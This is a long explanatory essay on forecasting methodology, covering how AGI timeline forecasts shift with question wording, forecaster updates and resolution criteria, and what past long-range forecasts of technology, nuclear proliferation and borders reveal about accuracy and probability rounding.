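The *AI 2027* team's medians can't be used directly in the formula, which needs probabilities for one fixed event. Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 can be only partly reconstructed. It was about 0.5 in April 2025, when his median was 2028, and 0.27 in early 2026. In November 2026 the team gave a range of 35% to 65% for AGI by the end of 2027, so his probability for the end of 2028 must have been higher than his own figure within that range. If it was 0.7, his total movement was about 0.24, while uncertainty fell by only 0.04. A rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 will on average have moved by 0.25 by the time the question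 resolves, so a total of 0.24 is not unusual, and it comes from one person's forecasts of one event.

The AI Futures Project records Lifland's median for AGI as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. It records Kokotajlo's as 2070 in 2018, then 2050, 2030, 2029 and 2027 by the end of 2022. These repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that both forecasters were slow to take in the evidence. They do not prove it, because the early figures are partly reconstructions and one surprise, that language models kept improving, could account for most of the moves. Both medians moved later between early 2025 and January 2026, then earlier again in 2026.

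Some of the movement came from fixing the model rather than from news about AI. When the team corrected its first model in 2025, its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30%. The test can't distinguish a correction from an overreaction, but in either case the first estimate was less reliable than it seemed.

Kokotajlo himself described the clearest departure from the rule. In December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates, and that he would revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to move it earlier. Under the rule, he should have made the expected change immediately. Three months later he moved the forecast a year and a half earlier, but the reasons he gave were new measurements and the impressive performance of a new model.

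## Surveys and Metaculus questions on human-level AI: how wording moves the date

The AI Futures Project switched its main forecast from AC to SAR, but it defined both exactly. Most forecasts of "human-level AI" or "AGI" use looser definitions, and their dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Surveys of AI researchers show this most clearly, because the organisers gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups. In one survey, two definitions that seem to describe almost the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

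### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace of AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and received 352 replies (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). A second survey in 2022 received 738. The third, in October 2023, went to people who had published in six leading journals and conferences the year before, and 2,778 replied (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

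Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, regardless of adoption, and exclude advantages that come from simply being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury.

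An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. Machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The respondents' combined forecasts put it much later in all three surveys:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
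| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

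A less demanding definition doesn't reliably bring the date forward either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Its respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same date as Grace's respondents gave in 2016 and 2022 for machines that beat people at every task. Perhaps people respond more to the general idea of human-level AI than to the exact definition.

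### "What year?" and "What probability?"

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for a date. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until each one. The other half saw fixed numbers of years and gave the probability of arrival by then. A person with a consistent set of beliefs would give matching answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing:

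| Question in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 10%? | 5 | 40 |
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

When asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median respondent said 20. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50% date at 2040 (17 years away) with the first wording and 2057 (34 years away) with the second. The published date of 2047 comes from combining answers to both wordings.

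The wording matters less when comparing surveys over time, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Respondents had clearly moved towards earlier dates, whatever the correct date was.

Combining the answers also takes judgment. When asked how long until a 50% chance of full automation, the median respondent said 70 years, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead, treated the two definitions as one milestone, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had moderate confidence that merging the definitions was an improvement and very low confidence that the median was better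 than the mean. He advised never reporting a single year.

People usually report a single year, most often 2047. Adamczewski found that the forecast for tasks had received far more attention than the one for occupations. Reports can also change the survey's wording. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes the milestone as AI doing every task "better or more cheaply" than humans, but the survey said "better *and* more cheaply", which is a much higher bar.

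Critics have mostly attacked the sample, which seems to be a smaller problem than the wording. About 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023. In defence of the sample, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The sample can't explain the 69-year gap between randomly chosen groups.

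### Newer surveys

The 2023 answers are now history. They date from before AI companies trained models to reason at length, and the respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a bet on the results, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them. (Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events.)

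A newer survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. In April and May 2026 it asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
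- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A footnote instead describes the milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is much harder than outperforming the 90th percentile.

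The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability of that, with a median of 80%, and then said when AGI would arrive on that assumption. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they said.

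### Metaculus: AGI as a list of tests

On Metaculus, thousands of people forecast the same written questions. One, open since January 2020, was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The site later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". Its author wanted a definition tied to established tests and chose four that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. A single "unified" system has to pass all four.

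| Requirement | State of play | Difficulty in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize (judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person) | Chatbots often pass as human in short text chats. | The Loebner contest was last held in 2019. |
| Score 90% on a robust Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it | Met in about 2023 | Models may have seen the questions in training. |
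| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics (600 points in 2016) from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023. | Outsiders can't inspect the training data. |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have found all the rooms, but with far more practice. | Someone has to run the test on a general model. |
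| Be "unified", for example by explaining its own SAT answers and describing its progress in the game | Chatbots can explain their answers. | It is unclear whether a chatbot that writes a separate program to play the game would count. |

The SAT requirement has aged worst. In 2020, limiting the training data to ten exams was a sensible way to rule out memorising. Companies now train models on much of the public internet and do not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot show that a model met the limit. Metaculus seems to have dropped the clause.

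A question with several requirements resolves when the last one is met, so the oddest requirement can set the date. Here that is probably the video game, Montezuma's Revenge. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* chose "no" specifically because of the game and the "unified" rule. Developers have little reason to spend money on a game from 1984, and a model could be doing a lawyer's job before anyone tests one on it. However, the rules also let a developer settle the question with a "confident credible statement", and if people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

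Metaculus also has a harder question, on "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio and the judges ask deliberately difficult questions. It must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. An AI that could do every office job would still not meet these criteria without a robot to assemble the model.

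Metaculus medians moved a long way in both directions. In October 2022 they were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. At one point the median for weakly general AI fell to October 2025. When 1,523 people had forecast *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, its median was October 2027, and the median for general AI was July 2032. The weakly general AI median was October 2026 with 1,581 forecasters and April 2027 with 1,674, when the question was still unresolved. So the forecast date for a set of tests that college graduates can easily pass moved later while AI was improving quickly. Some of that is the ordinary drift of a median as time passes without the event, and some probably reflects doubt about whether anyone will run the tests.

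Who answers a question can also move the date, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament this mattered at least as much as wording. The tournament had a question on "advanced AI" with four tests, including Montezuma's Revenge and the two-hour Turing test. Its requirements were stricter than those of the weak Metaculus question and looser than those of the general one, so if only wording mattered, its median should have fallen between 2028 and 2040. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* instead reports medians of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

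### Asking Nick Bostrom

Another question in the same tournament left the definition of AGI to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, by asking whether he would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. This question needs no list of tests, and Bostrom can consider anything that turns out to matter.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
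| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The first of these forecasts resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists it among the results to watch. If Bostrom says yes by the deadline, the logarithmic score will be −4.6 for a forecast of 1% and −2.4 for one of 9%. But the 9% is the median of only five people. The spread of their estimates roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%, though in a group of five, one person's change of mind could explain the increase.

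When a question depends on what a judge will say, forecasters have to predict both AI progress and the judge's response to it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do most mental work by 2030. If it does, they think there is a 50% chance that Bostrom will publicly call it AGI in time. If it doesn't, they think there is a 2% chance that he will say AGI exists anyway. Their forecast should be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%. The superforecasters' 1% could reflect doubt about AI progress, or an expectation that Bostrom will be cautious and slow to call an AI AGI.

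Bostrom's past work is only a partial guide to his standard. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts about machines able to carry out "most human professions", a much lower bar than Grace's requirement that machines do every task. Bostrom could use a different definition in 2030. The forecast for 2100 has a more basic problem, because Bostrom would be 127 and is unlikely to be alive.

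Superforecasters gave very different answers when the tournament or its follow-up survey described powerful AI in other ways:

| Milestone | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests for "advanced AI" | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 |

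Some of this makes sense, because an AI could pass four tests long before it could replace all workers, and it could replace many workers without the economy growing by 15%. But the follow-up survey also found a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than the 3.8% by 2070, even though growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. Hadshar notes that the last two rows came from that survey, which offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with other forecasters. Those rows also came from more people than the first two. The low figures for AGI and growth are hard to explain by timing, because ChatGPT came out while people were filling in the survey.

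### Checkable or meaningful

Forecasters still publish AGI dates that nobody will be able to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the October 2026 edition of the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months is just "AGI 2027", with no conditions to meet. The report is otherwise unusually good about grading its predictions. It counts a prediction as right only if every condition is met, and it marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

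Even within Google DeepMind, "AGI" has different meanings. Shane Legg, a co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, Digg reported in November 2026, meaning AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal in October, but he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could work out general relativity, which almost no human could do. The two dates are close together, but AI could meet Legg's standard on time and Hassabis's a decade late.

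A strict definition solves that problem but relies on tests that stand in for something harder to measure. A person who can do SAT mathematics, hold a conversation and learn a new video game can usually learn most office jobs. The same tests may show much less about an AI, since a developer can train it on each of them. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the creator will decide whether a system that satisfies the harder Metaculus question deserves the name AGI. The market gave a 76% chance that the system would not deserve the name, though few people had bet. A strict definition could also exclude an AI that nearly everyone calls AGI, if that AI has never played Montezuma's Revenge.

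Questions about narrow milestones are easier to settle. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR gave Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panelists therefore soon had useful feedback on how they judge the speed of AI progress. But a three-hour horizon is far from AGI, and they could have been right about it and still wrong by decades about other milestones.

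The panel question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it has. This depends less on one person than Bostrom's verdict does and is less rigid than a list of tests. But forecasters must then predict other people's opinions, which may lag behind the technology or run ahead of it.

Forecasts of AI's consequences have the same problem. After METR's November report, Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who found this kind of language confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Zvi separates the date when an AI has some ability from the dates when it changes the physical world, when human decisions stop mattering, and when everyone is dead. Only the last event needs no further definition to be clear.

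## Past forecasts of technology and world politics: vagueness, distance and rounding

Very few AI forecasts with horizons of ten years or more have resolved, so there is little direct evidence of their accuracy. Forecasts of technology and world politics go back much further, and many have reached their deadlines. Researchers have used them to study how often vague wording makes a forecast impossible to score, how fast accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and how much accuracy is lost when probabilities are rounded.

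### Forecasts for the year 2000

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts are when they look at least ten years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that makes such forecasts when it chooses grants. He noted that advocates and skeptics of long-range forecasting usually cite only a few successes or failures, so he wanted large collections of systematically checked forecasts. He found a few and commissioned another, of at least 400 forecasts, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

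Vague wording was one reason. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that whether this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Thousands of people were using computer networks well before 1991, but the internet didn't reach a billion users until about 2005. The forecast was therefore either right or about fourteen years too early. A strict reader could also say that it never came true, because the internet isn't "central".

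Another forecast, from 1972, put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can check this one, because the observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 in 2000. How good the forecast was still depends on the comparison:

- The predicted level was less than 3% too high.
- The level in 1972 was already about 327, so the predicted rise of 53 was almost a quarter larger than the real rise of 43.
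- The level reached 380 in about 2005, so the forecast was five years early over a horizon of 28 years.

The researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned always used the third kind of comparison, treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This led to some strange results. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early for their margin of error. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers gave it an error of 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Other forecasts, such as one that fusion would not be a significant energy source in 2000, do not predict an event that could be dated.

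Sometimes the wording was clear but the data were missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they estimated one from other years.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident, as with Kokotajlo's 2021 story. Muehlhauser rarely found a simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so he couldn't tell whether the successful ones had been hard to make. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

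Naming a judge can make almost any vague forecast clear, as in the tournament question about Nick Bostrom. Metaculus did this for a question on whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a disputed source of energy. Two named people would decide, and if they disagreed, three physicists would vote. Muehlhauser considered this method too expensive for most forecasts. The judge must also be named in advance, so the method can't help with predictions from 1964.

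### Futurists and their graders

Other reviewers have graded old predictions despite these problems. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on a review that Karnofsky commissioned from Arb, the research group whose scores for Isaac Asimov were the benchmark for Kokotajlo's. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. He chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because their fame came from their fiction and didn't depend on their predictions having come true. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, most of them about events at least 30 years ahead.

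Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, though Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two was sure to be right.

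Luu's *Futurist predictions* was much harsher. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and gave accuracy scores of 3% to the physicist Michio Kaku, 7% to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 10% to the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. Forecasts of military technology have scored much higher. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded several authors' forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, and judged them quite accurate. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

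These percentages depend on the grader at least as much as on the forecaster:

| Forecaster | Grader | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur | 86% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb | About half |
| Steve Yegge, a software engineer | Luu | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, an economist | Luu | 100% |

Diamandis counted 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found that 7% of its predictions were right. Caplan has a perfect score because he mostly bets against other people's bold claims, which makes his own predictions conservative.

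Individual verdicts are just as open to argument. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's article on LessWrong objected. People first went into space twelve years later, in 1961, but ordinary passengers still couldn't buy a ticket in 1999. The number of predictions found in a text can also vary. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, asked language models to find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. Ten of the predictions from a typical run matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score.

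Luu's explanation of why forecasters went wrong may be more useful than the percentages. The poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject and didn't examine their past mistakes, while the better ones knew their subjects deeply and learned from their errors. Luu picked the better ones from memory, so this comparison could be biased. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and was not accelerating. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the same turning point by 2029, so his predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years.

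Karnofsky concluded that the three writers had done about as well as a thoughtful person does at most things. He argued that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual guesses, because AI forecasters have compared arguments and estimated their own uncertainty. This work may help, but these reviews can't show that it does. Kurzweil took his work seriously and had plenty of data, but he still assumed an acceleration that didn't happen.

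### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

A better test needs clear questions, numerical probabilities and a long wait. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts clear questions about politics and economics and collected thousands of probabilities, but mostly for events only one to five years ahead. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and people often cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

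Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found that the experts' accuracy declined less with distance than he had expected, though they were not very accurate at either short or longer range. Their probabilities differed from the real frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to about 13%.

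Tetlock had also asked a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Thirteen people estimated in 1988 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirty-four people answered similar questions in 1997 and also estimated the chance that various borders would change by secession, war or negotiation.

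Tetlock counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their careers. By that definition, he had 11 specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders in 1997. The others were highly educated generalists. He avoided events that were impossible to predict, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and obvious ones, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so these three countries account for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions. At least one border changed in 9 of the 40 border questions, including Sudan's and Ukraine's.

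The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The fourth column is for an imaginary forecaster who knew what share of the events would happen, but not which ones, and gave that share as the probability of each event.

| Subject | Horizon | Events that happened | Imaginary forecaster | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
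| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores look good next to the 0.25 that someone gets by always saying 50%, because most of the events didn't happen. Giving every nuclear question a probability of zero would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. The imaginary forecaster is harder to beat, since that forecaster knows how many events there would be, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

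On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was half that of the imaginary forecaster. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also had fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, the event didn't happen in 15 of 66 cases, compared with 37 of 83 for the generalists.

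Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders. At a 25-year horizon, specialists gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened and generalists gave 41%, while both gave 14% to those that didn't. Both groups still did slightly better than the imaginary forecaster.

Tetlock and colleagues found that error, measured by the Brier score, rose by about 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. But part of the rise occurs because events become harder to predict over longer periods. More borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event with a 23% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. The imaginary forecaster's score, which measures that difficulty, rose by 0.08 for both subjects between 5 and 25 years, while the nuclear specialists' score rose by only 0.03. The nuclear specialists' advantage over the imaginary forecaster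 barely shrank between ten and 25 years, from 0.06 to 0.05. For borders, the advantage fell from 0.04 to 0.02. These differences are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

One of the 1997 forecasters explained why nuclear questions were easier. Many states could build a bomb, they wrote, but strong forces held most of them back. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and put North Korea five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. From the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues thought that most specialists reasoned this way and most generalists did not. They suggest that the science behind building a bomb is far better understood than the causes of a border change. The predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story were also better about technology than about society,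 although the two comparisons have little else in common.

The evidence is limited. Only three countries went nuclear, and a specialist who had noticed Pakistan's programme in 1997 got credit for it at all three horizons. Tetlock and colleagues ran their significance tests on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, as if each were a separate case. The specialists still kept their lead when the researchers counted only the hard cases, under several definitions of "hard". The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, which might have hidden some of their skill. The researchers concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

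A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years, and the generalists 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73 (lower is better). Scoring forecasts of AI catastrophe has the same weakness, because the people who give the lowest probabilities will score best every year until a catastrophe happens.

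### Adding up risk over time

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's answers for different horizons were consistent. A constant risk compounds over time, so a 20% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.8², or 36%, over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, over 25. Adding the chances instead gives 40% and 100%. On average, the forecasters' answers were about 8 percentage points from the compounded figures, closer than they were to the sums. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the compounded figures.

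This matters for AI because forecasters often give probabilities for several dates. Risk doesn't have to stay constant, so someone who expects a bottleneck can reasonably give 20% within five years and only 25% within 25 years. But a forecaster who has no such reason and stays close to the first number will give probabilities that are too low for distant dates.

The average of a group's forecasts was also more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The gain was largest at 25 years, probably because individual errors were largest there and cancelled out. Tetlock and colleagues then projected their error curves beyond 25 years. Shortly after 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. This is weak evidence, because the projection extends three data points to four times their range and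 always saying 50% is an easy benchmark to beat.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. American intelligence agencies still use words for probabilities, and their official guidelines divide the range into seven categories, from "remote" to "almost certain". Many analysts think anything finer would be false precision.

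Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world affairs, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers could give any percentage. At the end of each year, the organisers named the best 2% "superforecasters".

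The researchers rounded every forecast after the fact and measured how much worse the scores became. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, and a reader learns about as much as from "we judge that this will happen". Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. With seven bins, each is about 14 points wide, and any forecast in the top bin, from 85.7% to 100%, becomes 92.9%.

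If an event forecast at 97% happens, the forecast's Brier score is (0.97 − 1)² = 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 92.9% worsens the score to 0.0051, more than five times as large. If the event doesn't happen, rounding improves the score from 0.941 to 0.862, because the rounded forecast was less confident. If events forecast at 97% happen 97% of the time, rounding worsens the average score from 0.0291 to 0.0308, or by about 6%.

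The same calculation for a forecast near the middle gives a very different result:

| Rounded to | Average score for a 97% forecast | Increase | Average score for a 62% forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0291 | – | 0.2356 | – |
| Seven bins | 0.0308 | 6% | 0.2361 | 0.2% |
| Three bins | 0.0478 | 64% | 0.2500 | 6% |
| Two bins | 0.0775 | 166% | 0.2525 | 7% |

Rounding discards most of the information in a confident, accurate forecast but does little harm to an uncertain one, whose error comes mostly from chance.

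Friedman and colleagues calculated the percentage increase for each question and then averaged across questions. The table gives the mean increase, with the median in brackets:

| Group | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people working in teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
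| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding forecasts into seven bins reduced accuracy very little for the group as a whole. The mean loss was 1.9%, which was not statistically different from zero, although the median loss was. Two or three bins were clearly too few for everyone, including forecasters with no training.

The superforecasters' percentages are very large mainly because their scores were so close to zero. Their median score on a question was 0.032, compared with 0.121 for all forecasters, so even a small increase is a large percentage of their score. Taking the mean of the percentages exaggerates this further. Suppose rounding raises a forecaster's score from 0.002 to 0.0625 on one question and from 0.20 to 0.21 on another. The increases are 3,025% and 5%, which average 1,515%, but the forecaster's average score rises by only 35%.

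The medians are a better guide to a typical question. A score of 0.032 that gets 10.2% worse becomes about 0.035, which hardly matters. If it gets 141.7% worse, it becomes about 0.077, which is a real loss of information but still better than most of the other forecasters scored without any rounding.

Where the categories begin and end can matter more than how many there are. The intelligence agencies' 2015 guidelines also have seven categories, but those at the ends are very narrow, with "almost certain" starting at 95%. Rounding to those categories worsened superforecasters' accuracy scores by 6.1% on average, compared with 40.4% for seven equal categories. Most of the benefit of the superforecasters' precision therefore came from the ends of the scale, where they could tell a 2% event from a 10% event.

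When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, rounding to seven equal bins slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole. Under logarithmic scoring, which punishes confident errors more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. The forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts more cautious.

The researchers also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer detectably reduced accuracy. The average was 6.1 bins across questions. For individual superforecasters it was 11.3, or about nine percentage points per bin. Detecting a small loss takes many forecasts, so these numbers probably understate people's precision, but they don't support a forecast as precise as 17.3%. One hour of randomly assigned training in probability and working in a team were each associated with slightly finer precision.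 Education and mathematical ability made no clear difference.

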